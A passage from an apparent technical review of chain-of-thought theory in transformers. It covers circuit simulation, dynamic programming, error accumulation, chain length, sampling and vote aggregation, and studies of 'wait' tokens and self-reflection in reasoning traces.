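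The method saves work by reusing values. A 2-by-2 grid has only two paths, but a 100-by-100 grid has about 2 × 10^58, and the method needs only 10,000 values to handle them. The longest chain of arrows in that grid passes through 199 cells, so many of the values could be computed in parallel. A model that writes one value at a time therefore takes more sequential steps than necessary.

The grid also needs more memory than parity. A model that goes through the large grid row by row must look back 100 values to find the cell above the current one, so its state is the last 100 values, not just the latest.

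### One gate per token

A circuit is already a dependency graph, with gates as its points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to show that a transformer can evaluate a circuit by writing the value of one gate per token. They illustrate it with a circuit that has two inputs, a gate 3 that computes NOT of input 1, and a gate 4 that computes AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the chain is as follows:

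| Current position | Instruction for the next gate | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NOT of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | AND of 2 and 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The position encodings contain the instructions. Each one gives the number of the current gate, the type of the next gate, and the numbers of that next gate's two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. Because each written value is fed back in at the first layer, a network with a fixed number of layers can evaluate a circuit of any depth.

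According to the theorem, if a problem has circuits with T(n) gates, where T is a polynomial, a transformer can solve it with about T(n) tokens. The number of layers and the number of bits in each internal number stay fixed. Only the width of the vectors grows, in proportion to log n, because the vectors have to hold gate numbers. The layer-norm hash of Merrill and Sabharwal needs more precise numbers as the text gets longer, whereas this construction spreads each address over more low-precision numbers.

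The drawback is that the position encodings contain the whole program, and each input length needs its own encodings. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. This class is larger than P because there need not be an algorithm that produces the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks keep the same weights at every input length, which is closer to how people use a language model. The gate-by-gate method also takes slightly longer to simulate a Turing machine, because a run of T steps becomes a circuit of about T·log T gates.

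Li and colleagues prove that each token can carry the output of an entire TC0 circuit, rather than a single gate such as an AND, if the vectors may have polynomial width and the numbers about log n bits. A subproblem can therefore be as large as whatever one forward pass can compute, so what counts as a single step depends on the network.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. A network trained on chains sees more labels than one trained only on answers, and the extra labels, rather than serial depth, could explain a better score. To rule this out, they added a "hint" condition, in which the network had to predict the same intermediate values at its input positions but never received them back as input. On a series of shuffles of five objects, networks with a chain learned the task, while accuracy without a chain stayed mostly at about 20%, the rate expected from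 guessing. On sums modulo 7, which parallel computation handles well, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths.

The other two tasks were repeated squaring modulo a prime, which a one-layer network with a chain could do, and evaluating a random circuit. The circuit's gates were listed in the input, so the network could not rely on a program stored in its position encodings. On all three tasks that seem to require serial work, the chain beat the hints, by the widest margin in shallow networks. The labels were the same in both conditions, so feeding the values back must account for much of the gain. But each network trained on unlimited fresh examples of a single length, so the results don't show how well it would handle longer inputs.

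### Dynamic programming

The grid method is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of subproblems. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can carry out a large class of such methods. They write the answer to subproblem i as

dp(i) = f(n, i, s_g(n,i), dp(h(n,i)))

where n is the size of the input, s is the input itself, g selects the input entries that the subproblem needs, and h selects the earlier subproblems. In the grid, g selects the number in the current cell, h selects the cells above and to the left, and f adds the number to the larger of their two values. A last function combines some of the results into the final answer, for instance by taking their maximum.

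The chain lists each subproblem with its value, and then the answer. At every step the network determines which subproblem comes next, finds its inputs, copies them with attention, and applies f to them.

Each subproblem may use only a fixed number of inputs and earlier values. The Catalan numbers break this rule because computing each one uses all the earlier ones. Splitting the work into smaller subproblems can get around this restriction. For example, the obvious method for finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list compares each entry with all the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues instead use a running maximum, so that each subproblem makes one comparison and updates one value. A list of 100 numbers then requires 5,050 subproblems.

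The theorem has two more substantial assumptions. The number of subproblems and all the values must grow at most polynomially with the input length, which again excludes the Catalan numbers because they grow exponentially. Small networks of fixed size must also be able to approximate f, g, h and the rule for choosing the next subproblem. The model's depth, width and number of heads then stay constant at every length, although its weights may change with the maximum length and grow polynomially. The proof also simplifies the output by representing each subproblem and its value as a single vector. The system rounds this vector to the nearest valid one and feeds it back as input, without using a vocabulary of tokens.

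Feng and colleagues prove results with real tokens for two tasks in ordinary mathematical notation, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can do either task in one pass for inputs of every length. With a chain of thought, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for the equations. The arithmetic chain carries out one operation per line and copies the rest, so 2 × (3 + 1) becomes 2 × 4 and then 8. The copying makes the text grow roughly with the square of the expression's length, but the latest line contains everything still needed.

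In one set of experiments, three-layer transformers trained on a million worked solutions reached almost perfect accuracy on four tasks: arithmetic, linear equations, longest increasing subsequences, and edit distance (the lowest total weight of edits that turn one string into another). Some of the equation solutions were about 500 tokens long, and the networks wrote them without help at test time. Networks trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with up to five layers, and got worse as the problems grew.

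The arithmetic networks also stayed above 95% accuracy when 30% of the training solutions had a missing step and a wrong token. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Three layers were enough, although the proof uses five, so training may have found a more efficient method than the proof's.

### Inferring a relation from its parts

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes a reason for intermediate steps that would apply even if one forward pass had all the depth it needed. A text about France may name its capital, and a text about Paris may describe its climate, but few texts mention both France and the climate of its capital. A model trained on such texts has learned each fact but has little direct evidence linking France to that climate. If it writes "Paris" before describing the climate, it makes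 two predictions that each resemble something in its training data.

Suppose that A makes B 80% likely, and that C has a probability of 90% when B is true and 20% when it is false. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C|A) = P(B|A)·P(C|B) + P(not B|A)·P(C|not B) = 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.76

A language model usually picks a value for B, writes it, and predicts C from that value instead of writing out this sum. Its estimate is 0.9 in four runs out of five and 0.2 in the fifth. Only the average over many runs approaches 0.76. A single run may therefore be further from the truth than a direct guess, even if the runs are correct on average.

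Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce the average error in a simple case. The variables form a line, Y_1 to Y_N, in which each depends only on the one before. Training shows only neighbouring pairs. The learner q minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where H is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, p is the distribution of the training data, and u is the uniform distribution, which pulls the learner towards an even guess. For neighbours, the best q is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. For a pair that never occurs together, the data term is absent and only the even guess is left. Chaining the neighbours gives

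λ · (true probability) + (1 − λ) · (even guess), with λ between 0 and 1

so the squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. This difference is the "reasoning gap".

Using the numbers above, suppose each learned probability is 0.9 times the true probability plus 0.1 times 0.5. The learner then estimates 0.77 for B, and 0.86 or 0.23 for C depending on B. Combining these gives 0.715, which is much closer to the true value of 0.76 than the direct guess of 0.5.

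The proof also requires the probabilities of each outcome to add up to 1 across the possible conditions, as the paper's appendix states. The example violates this requirement, since 0.9 + 0.2 is 1.1. The chain is still more accurate than the direct guess here, but it isn't always. If B had a probability of 3/7 instead of 0.8, the true answer would be exactly 0.5, so the direct guess would be right by luck and the chain would be slightly off. Prystawski and colleagues can relax the requirement if the learner falls back on the target's overall frequency instead of an even guess, as they observed in practice.

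The researchers tested the idea on networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with 100 random links. They trained a transformer with about 33 million parameters on a million samples, each showing a few variables from one neighbourhood of the network. Some strongly related pairs of variables never appeared together in training, and the model had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. The researchers compared direct answers with three kinds of chain: the ideal intermediate variables, randomly chosen irrelevant ones, and variables the model generated itself. For the chains, they averaged the estimates over ten runs.

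With neighbourhood data, the ideal variables and the model's own choices improved clearly on a direct answer, and by about the same amount. Irrelevant variables made no difference, so extra text alone was not enough. In 70% of cases the model's own chain included enough variables to fully account for the connection between the pair. The benefit disappeared for networks that had seen nearly all the variables in every sample, and for networks whose samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another. It also depended on averaging over runs, since with only one or two the chains were worse than a direct answer.

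The direct answers were almost perfect for related pairs that had occurred together in training. So the model could generally answer in one pass, but it hadn't learned a connection for the other pairs. Learning from neighbourhoods also took less data. With neighbourhood data and its own chains, a model reached its best accuracy after about 200 million training tokens, while a model trained on the complete samples, including the test pairs, needed about 650 million to match it with direct answers.

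These findings depend on strong links, which the researchers selected for. With weak links, the target's overall frequency would already be a good estimate, so the chain would add little. The locality account may explain why chains sometimes help with factual questions that need little computation, but it does not explain the failures on parity, where every relevant bit is in the prompt.

### Learning from labelled subproblems

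A decomposition helps a model only if the model can learn it during training. This is much easier when the training data include the correct answer to every subproblem. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that including these answers can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable.

The main example is the parity of a secret half of the bits. If four of eight bits count, the labels are the parity of the first two, the parity of the other two, and the parity of those two results. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the network receives the correct earlier labels as input regardless of its own predictions. At test time it has to use its own predictions. Under these conditions, a simple recurrent network reaches any desired accuracy after a number of updates that is polynomial in the number of bits.

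The same proof covers every problem in P, because these problems all have polynomial-size circuits and the training data can supply the value of each gate. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these problems from questions and answers alone. For example, a good cipher is quick to compute with the key, but its outputs look random to anyone without it. Training data that included the value of every gate would reveal the cipher's intermediate steps.

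Wies and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on transformers the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model. With 32 bits, the network had learned nothing from answers alone after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily with labels.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki) shows why labelled subproblems make parity easier to learn. The paper codes bits as 1 and −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. For each labelled subproblem, computing the gradient in effect multiplies every pair of earlier values by the label and adds the results over all training examples. With 10,000 examples, the total is 10,000 for the correct pair, because the product is always 1, but typically only around 100 in size for a wrong pair, because 1 and −1 are about equally common. One update is then enough to direct attention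 to the correct pairs. If training supplies only the final parity of 32 secret bits out of 64, no pair stands out, and the secret bits could be any of about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets.

That result relies on teacher forcing. Without it, an early mistake corrupts the input to all later subproblems. Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter that runs the network on extra, unlabelled strings and blocks the later levels of the tree while the earlier ones still produce uninformative values. The network then learns one level per update, so it needs five updates for 32 bits. The network works from its own intermediate values, but the loss still compares all of them with the correct ones.

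In an experiment with 64-bit strings and 32 secret bits, Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training. The networks trained with teacher forcing and with the filter both solved the problem. A network that worked from its own values without a filter got better at the early subproblems but never predicted the final answer, and its training eventually became unstable. The fourth network also applied itself repeatedly to produce a chain, but only its final answer counted towards the loss, and it learned nothing. So being able to produce a chain is not enough if the training signal carries no information about what the chain should contain.

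If the same fixed rule produces every token, the number of training examples needed can depend on the complexity of one step rather than the number of steps, a result that *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Joshi and colleagues (2025). This makes sense because a 100-step chain contains 100 examples of the same rule. But the result does not show whether ordinary training would find the rule.

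Huang and colleagues address that gap in a proof from November 2025. They analyse gradient descent on a one-layer transformer without position encodings. The input is a list of clauses such as "b = −a", each deriving one variable's value from another's, and the transformer learns from correct chains for short lists. They prove that it learns to apply the clauses in sequence, even when the clauses are permutations of five or more objects. This makes theirs the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer an NC1-complete problem.

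How well the network handles longer lists depends on the kind of operation. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation leads from any position to any other. With operations like this, a network trained on lists of a fixed length can handle lists of length d^c, where d is the maximum length in the setting and c is some constant between 0 and 1. With permutations, many operations have the same effect on a given object. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move the first object to second place. The irrelevant clauses then draw more attention away from the right one, and the network can handle only lists that are a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. Experiments on rotations of six positions and permutations of five objects showed the same contrast.

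The proof also covers a remedy in which the network writes chains for lists twice as long as before, trains on them as if they were correct, and repeats. Each round doubles the length it can handle, so about ten rounds take it from lists of one clause to lists of a thousand. Only the first round needs correct chains supplied from outside.

None of these positive results covers a model rewarded only for its final answers. The results of Wies and colleagues require the correct value of every subproblem, as do those of Kim and Suzuki, even without teacher forcing. The doubling method uses chains the model writes itself, but it starts from a network that has already learned the correct procedure. The negative results don't settle the matter either, because they concern networks that start with no knowledge of the solution, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model trained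 on many worked examples. If such a model occasionally writes a correct chain, rewards can make correct chains more common. This would be slow for a secret parity, because a guess earns the reward half the time, whatever chain precedes it.

### When errors accumulate

Every extra subproblem is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the model never repairs an error, then the probability that all 100 steps of a chain are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%.

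Wies and colleagues use a cruder bound that doesn't require independence. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct earlier values as input. For 100 steps at 99.9% accuracy, the bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% from the exact calculation. At 99% accuracy, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of a wrong answer.

An incorrect chain can still end in the right answer, depending on how later steps use the mistaken value. In a running parity, two errors cancel, so if each step is right 99% of the time, the final parity after 100 bits is right about 57% of the time, although only 37% of the chains have no errors. In the grid, writing 2 instead of 3 for the bottom left cell doesn't change the answer, because the last step uses the larger value, 4, but writing 5 instead of 4 for the top right cell changes the answer to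 10.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) turns this into a general theory. It separates an answer map, which answers one question at a time, from a chain rule, which forms the next question from the earlier questions and answers. In the paper's example, 7 × 26, the chain rule forms the questions 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42, and the answer map gives 14, 140, 42 and 182.

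They then bound the overall error by the sum of two parts. The first is the error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. The second is the change in the final answer when earlier mistakes alter the last question. If the model gives 15 for 7 × 2 and makes no other mistake, it then gets 150 and ends with 192. The first part is zero, because the model would have added 140 and 42 correctly. The second part is 10, ten times the original mistake.

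The first part explains why a chain helps, because it is small when the last question resembles the training data, even if the original question doesn't. A model that has seen only single-digit products, multiples of ten and additions can work out 4 × 23 by adding 4 × 20 and 4 × 3. Prystawski and colleagues found the same advantage for variables that never occurred together.

The second part depends on how strongly each component magnifies differences. Let φ be the largest factor by which the answer map can magnify a difference between two questions, and let δ be the corresponding factor for the chain rule. Let ε be the model's largest error on any single question. If each new question depends on the previous answer, the gap between the actual and the correct question grows at most as

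next gap = δ · (φ · current gap + ε)

After K steps, the earlier mistakes can change the final answer by at most φ·δ·α·ε, where

α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + ... + (φδ)^(K−2)

This gives three cases:

| φδ | α after 11 steps | α after 101 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | Bounded |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | Linear |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | Exponential |

The formula holds if φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1. Otherwise, the product φδ can be misleading because a new question can also depend directly on an earlier question, bypassing the answer map and its damping effect. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the product is 0.75, but the worst-case gap eventually grows by half at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is exact in all these cases, meaning that some model and chain rule reach it.

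They also prove that no such bound is possible if the answer map, the chain rule or the way of scoring errors can magnify a difference without limit. The model can then be almost exactly right on every question, and perfect on the correct last question, and still make the largest possible error.

The theory suits numerical answers better than symbolic ones. When a symbolic answer can only be right or wrong, one mistake among millions of possible questions raises ε to its maximum, so the bound is of little use. The 99% calculation is more useful for these answers because it uses the average error rate. Zhang and colleagues also assume a chain rule that is known in advance, a fixed number of steps and no random sampling, whereas a language model has to generate its own questions and determine when to stop. Neither the theory nor the 99% calculation includes a separate mechanism for detecting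 and correcting errors.

### The best length for a chain

If each step carries some risk, a model should not split a problem further than it has to. But cramming too much into one step is risky as well. A toy calculation shows how the two risks combine. Suppose a problem takes 100 elementary operations, which the model divides evenly among its written steps. Each step has a 0.2% chance of a slip, such as a copying error, plus 0.002% times the square of the number of operations in the step:

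| Written steps | Operations per step | Error per step | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4% | 96% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.202% | 82% |

The best number of steps here is ten. It would be 20 for a problem with twice as many operations, and five for a model four times as reliable at combining operations. So under these assumptions, the best length increases with problem size and decreases with the model's ability.

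This result depends on the assumption that the risk in a step grows with the square of the number of operations in it. If the risk grew only in proportion to the number of operations, splitting them up would not reduce the total risk, and a single step would always be best. Long chains are worthwhile when doing several operations in one pass is disproportionately harder than doing them one at a time. The depth limit and the sensitivity of functions like parity are reasons to expect this for some problems, but they don't provide the numbers needed to predict the best chain length for a real model.

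Experiments give firmer evidence about chains that are too short. Lee and colleagues hypothesized in 2025 that every problem has its own minimum chain length. When Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with word limits, the results were consistent with this hypothesis.

The evidence on overly long chains is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues list "overthinking", unnecessary reasoning that makes results worse, among the known failures of chain of thought. But in the experiments of Prystawski and colleagues, models often wrote many more variables than they needed, and within each type of training data, accuracy was only weakly related to the length of the chain. The irrelevant values did no harm because later predictions didn't depend on them. In terms of the dependency graph, an unnecessary step is harmful only if a later step uses its result, so the number of tokens alone is a poor measure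 of risk.

*Think Less, Locally* (November 2026) trains a model to stop based on the state of its reasoning instead of at a fixed length. The method splits the model's chain at paragraph breaks, where the model could either continue or conclude, and looks for breaks where the model already has enough information to answer but goes on reasoning. From those points it generates shorter continuations that still reach the correct answer, and it trains the model to prefer them. The best length can then differ between problems, and even between two attempts at the same problem.

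## Sampling, search and revision

A language model draws each token at random, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. The constructions so far leave out this randomness. In them, the network follows an algorithm and writes out the steps in order, as with the running parity, where the question determines every token. They also end at the answer, whereas reasoning models often continue after reaching one. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a reasoning trace as a series of chunks, each with its own intermediate answer. A model may try a method in one chunk, check the result in the next, then abandon it and start again. The length of such a trace depends partly on chance, and much of the text may contribute nothing to the final solution.

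### Summing over chains

Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the answer. The model samples z given x, then y given both, so the probability of an answer is

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) · P(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. Statisticians call z a latent variable, because it affects the result but is not part of it. A single run follows one chain and so one term of the sum.

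Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 20 are divisible by 2 or 5. There are ten multiples of 2 and four multiples of 5, but 10 and 20 are both, so the answer is 12. Imagine a model with only three possible chains:

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Then answers 12 | Then answers 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4 = 14 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| The ten even numbers, plus 5 and 15 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

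The first chain counts 10 and 20 twice, and the model corrects this only one time in ten when it gives the answer. The total probability of 12 is 0.04 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for 14. The most likely chain therefore leads to 14, although the most likely answer is 12. (Choosing the likeliest token at every step does not even guarantee the likeliest chain, because a likely opening may split into many unlikely continuations.)

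A real model has too many possible chains to add up, but sampling several and taking the most common answer approximates the result. In this example, one run is right 64% of the time, a vote over five runs 75%, and a vote over 25 runs 93%. Prystawski and colleagues applied the same principle by averaging their model's estimates over ten runs.

Voting finds the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. If the two totals were reversed, so that the correct answer had a probability of 0.36, a vote over 25 runs would be right only about 7% of the time.

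### What randomness adds

Most theorems about chains of thought concern yes-or-no problems, but a language model defines a probability for every string. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore compare such models with probabilistic machines, which choose among possible steps at random. In their definition, the model writes a string s that mixes reasoning tokens with output, and a simple function φ deletes the reasoning tokens. The probability of an output y is then the total probability of all the strings that reduce to it:

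P(y) = Σ p(s), over all s with φ(s) = y

This same sum over chains can produce distributions that some networks cannot produce directly. For example, suppose a machine secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then reports a series of flips. To predict the next flip from the earlier ones, a network has to track how far heads are ahead of tails, because each extra head multiplies the odds of the first coin by nine. That lead can be any whole number, so no fixed number of states can record it. With reasoning tokens, the network can pick a coin at random, write down its name, and generate every flip from that coin. Deleting the name leaves exactly the right distribution over flips.

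Nowak and colleagues prove this for all probabilistic finite automata. A fixed-precision recurrent network can represent only the deterministic ones, in which the output so far determines the current state. With reasoning tokens, both fixed-precision recurrent networks and fixed-precision transformers can represent all of them. With reasoning tokens and unlimited precision, both kinds of network can represent exactly the distributions that probabilistic Turing machines can. These results again concern only expressive power.

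Random choices may also make some problems easier. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) studies approximate counting, which means estimating the number of solutions to a problem. For example, the formula "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true for 7 of the 16 ways to assign true and false to its variables. A model can estimate this number by writing down random assignments and checking what share of them make the formula true. This method fails when solutions are very rare, but better sampling methods handle such formulas efficiently even then. A model can carry out these better methods in a chain of polynomial length. Xu and Sato prove that a model whose hidden steps involve no sampling, such as one that uses continuous thoughts, cannot always match this.

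The proof assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many complexity theorists expect instead that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart, in which case this advantage would disappear.

### Waiting for a hard step

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how long a model needs to find a good chain, which the sum over chains does not show. The paper treats reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a whole statement, such as a sentence or an equation. Easy steps, like rearranging an equation, connect statements into dense clusters. The model rarely takes the hard steps, like applying the right theorem, that lead from one cluster to another.

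Suppose there are K clusters of about M statements each, and let ε be the approximate probability of taking a hard step where one is available. The model wanders quickly around its current cluster, so it spends about 1/M of its time at a statement from which it could leave. On each visit it leaves with probability ε, so an escape takes about M/ε steps. If a problem needs about K hard steps, then, up to logarithmic factors,

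expected number of steps ≈ K·M/ε

With five clusters of 100 statements and a probability of one in 100,000, this gives 50 million steps, nearly all of them easy steps that reach no new statements. The waiting times are roughly exponential, so a model that has already wandered for a long time is no closer to escaping than when it started. The expected time depends mostly on a few unlikely transitions, and doubling their probability halves it, whereas the running time of a fixed algorithm depends on the number of operations.

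This suggests using search to find the hard steps. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues analyse, several random walks start from the same statement and explore until they have mapped its cluster. The procedure then records the first step that takes a walk outside the map as a hard step. Finding nearly all the hard steps this way takes about as long as solving one problem without search. Reinforcement learning can then reward the recorded steps, which makes the model more likely to take them on every later problem and hardly changes its other behaviour. A smaller model can also learn just the transitions between clusters. It then gets from one cluster to another in a number of steps proportional to K, however small ε was.

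Rewarding every unlikely step would not work, because some steps within a cluster are unlikely too. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a task where each hard step changes a hidden value and the learner must predict the final value. A learner given only the chain and its immediate surroundings cannot distinguish the hard steps from other unlikely ones. It does almost no better than guessing when K is large, even after any polynomial amount of gradient training.

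The account explains why training on a few crucial steps could help more than training on whole solutions. But Kim and colleagues assume the clusters and do not test whether the reasoning of real language models has this structure. Every step in their graph is also valid, so a model can get stuck but never makes a mistake and has no need to check its work.

### Improving an estimate

In another group of theories, each step improves an approximate answer. The standard example is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an estimate in the direction that reduces its error. Suppose the task is to find w in y = w·x from the single example x = 1, y = 2. If each step removes half the remaining error, the estimates are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on towards 2. If the model mistakenly writes 1.2 instead of 1.5, the next estimates are 1.6 and 1.8, so later steps correct the mistake without a separate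 check.

Exact state updates behave differently:

| | Running parity | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Each step reads | One new bit | All the examples again |
| Result after half the steps | Says nothing about the final parity of random bits | A rough answer |
| Effect of one wrong value | Reverses the final answer | Shrinks with every later step |
| Number of steps | Set by the length of the input | Set by the accuracy required |

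Huang, Wang and Lee showed in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) that a transformer trained on such sequences of estimates can learn to approximate several steps of gradient descent. The repair works only if the model has learned a good enough update rule. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan calculate when repeated updates help. Their model is a single simplified attention layer that estimates the coefficients of an unknown linear relationship from examples. It is trained to make the best estimate in one step. At test time, the model appends each estimate to its input as a new token and applies the same layer again.

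The outcome depends on the number of training problems and the number of examples in each problem, both relative to the number of coefficients. By their formula, the threshold for 100 coefficients and 200 noise-free examples per problem is 350 training problems. Above the threshold, the error shrinks exponentially towards zero with more steps, while below it the error may fall at first but eventually grows without limit. Just below the threshold, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the distance from it, so a model with slightly too little training can still benefit from a long chain if it stops in time.

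With only 50 examples for the 100 coefficients, the prompt contains too little information to determine the answer. The threshold rises to 600 training problems, and even a well-trained model keeps at least half of its initial squared error, however long it continues. One step in the derivation has not been rigorously proved, but the formulas agree closely with simulations. Small networks with ordinary softmax attention also showed the same three patterns.

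*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) examines models trained on the steps themselves. The training data consists of short runs of gradient descent, all starting from zero. The model can't learn how to use its current estimate from the first step, because that estimate is zero, so a run of K steps provides K − 1 useful ones. If each problem has at least as many examples as coefficients, the model learns the exact rule once the total number of useful steps exceeds the number of coefficients. For 100 coefficients, 101 problems with two steps each or 11 problems with 11 steps each are enough. The model can then correctly continue runs well past the lengths used in training.

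With less training, the model can fail in two ways. It can add the same amount at every step without correcting for what it has already added, or each step can also magnify the existing error. These failures correspond, respectively, to the linear and exponential growth in the bound of Zhang and colleagues. When problems have fewer examples than coefficients, more training data can move the model from the first failure to the second before it learns the rule. Small trained networks also got worse before they improved.

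Both papers study vectors of numbers and one-layer networks, so they describe refinement in a written argument only by analogy. A model that works out its answer a second time might be improving its first attempt or drawing another sample. Refinement should bring later answers closer to the truth than earlier ones, whereas independent samples would have the same spread however many came before them.

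### Checks and restarts in real traces

Real traces show little steady improvement from one answer to the next. *First Try Matters* (2025) extracted the successive candidate answers from the reasoning of eight models. More than 90% of the answers after the first repeated the previous one, whether it was right or wrong. The models rarely changed a wrong answer to the right one. They also reconsidered their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, although hard problems presumably lead to more mistakes.

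The checks can still be useful despite this finding, since confirming a correct answer is part of their purpose. On problems a model nearly always gets right, even independent attempts would agree. The method also starts counting at the first candidate answer, so it misses any mistake the model corrects before then.

Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, looked at the moves within a trace. Their main aim was to shorten reasoning, and they did this by turning frequent phrases such as "Wait, hold on" into single tokens and training three models to use them. In April they published an analysis that sorts these phrases by keyword into nine categories and compares which categories follow one another in correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems:

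| Move | Next move | More common in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring back to the problem | Changing strategy | Correct traces | 3.0 |
| Verification | Changing strategy | Correct traces | 2.1 |
| Backtracking | Changing strategy | Correct traces | 1.5 |
| Ordering the steps | Ordering the steps | Incorrect traces | 3.7 |
| Referring back to the problem | Hedging | Incorrect traces | 2.1 |
| Raising a counterargument | Referring back to the problem | Incorrect traces | 2.0 |

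Models go back to the problem in both correct and incorrect traces, but a new approach tends to follow in correct traces and more doubt in incorrect ones. This is consistent with a model that moves around within a cluster until it takes a hard step out.

But the ratios are correlations across a pool of easy and hard problems. Hard problems would probably lead to more hedging and more wrong answers even if hedging did no harm. The keyword rules are also crude. They count ", right" as verification and ", but" as a counterargument, whether or not the model checks or disputes anything. Zhao and colleagues present the patterns as descriptive and did not test whether they predict which new traces are correct.

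### Does "wait" mark a change of course?

Researchers who count self-reflection by searching for set words and phrases are mostly counting the word "wait." *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for 17 such words and phrases, and "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the cases it found.

How often a model writes "wait" depends largely on its training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the published training stages of many open models. They examined 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning without first training on worked reasoning, and whose starting versions almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still wrote the word fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on"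 did not take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces adopted the word.

OLMo-3's developers released every training stage, so we can trace when the model began using the word. Its rate was about 0.04 per thousand tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 after the next, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. So models can learn to reason much better without the word, and a high count may mainly reflect a model's training data.

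A word such as "wait" can carry information even if the model inherited it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. The paper calls those before the jump "rethink" waits, as in "Wait, but in this case", and those after it "recall" waits, which typically introduce a double check of a solution the model has already reached. On this evidence, only "rethink" waits could mark a change of course, and even they may not cause the jump.

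A more direct test is to give the model an error to find. Kou and colleagues take a series of correct steps, make a copy with one arithmetic mistake, and let the model continue from each. They then record whether "wait" or a similar marker appears within two sentences. Let H be the share of continuations with a marker after a mistake and F the share after correct steps. Two numbers summarise the result:

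d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0. A high d′ means that the marker separates mistakes from correct steps well, and a low c means that the model writes it readily in either case. For example, if H is 60% and F is 20%, d′ is about 1.1 and c about 0.3. If training raises these shares to 80% and 40%, the model reacts to more of the mistakes, but d′ is still 1.1. Only c has changed, to −0.3, because the model writes the marker more often everywhere.

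In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made the marker better at distinguishing mistakes from correct steps, and also made the model write it more readily. A "wait" from this model is therefore some evidence that it has detected a problem, but a single one may be a false alarm.

The marker can also matter when the model has not detected a mistake. The model might write it by chance, recheck a step because a recheck usually follows that word, and only then find a mistake. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) hints at this. The model was less confident in the first word of reflections that merely affirmed the preceding reasoning than in the first word of other reflections, so another run might have skipped the check. However, a language model classified the reflections in that study, and Kou and colleagues found that such automated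 judges can reverse the trends that human readers see.

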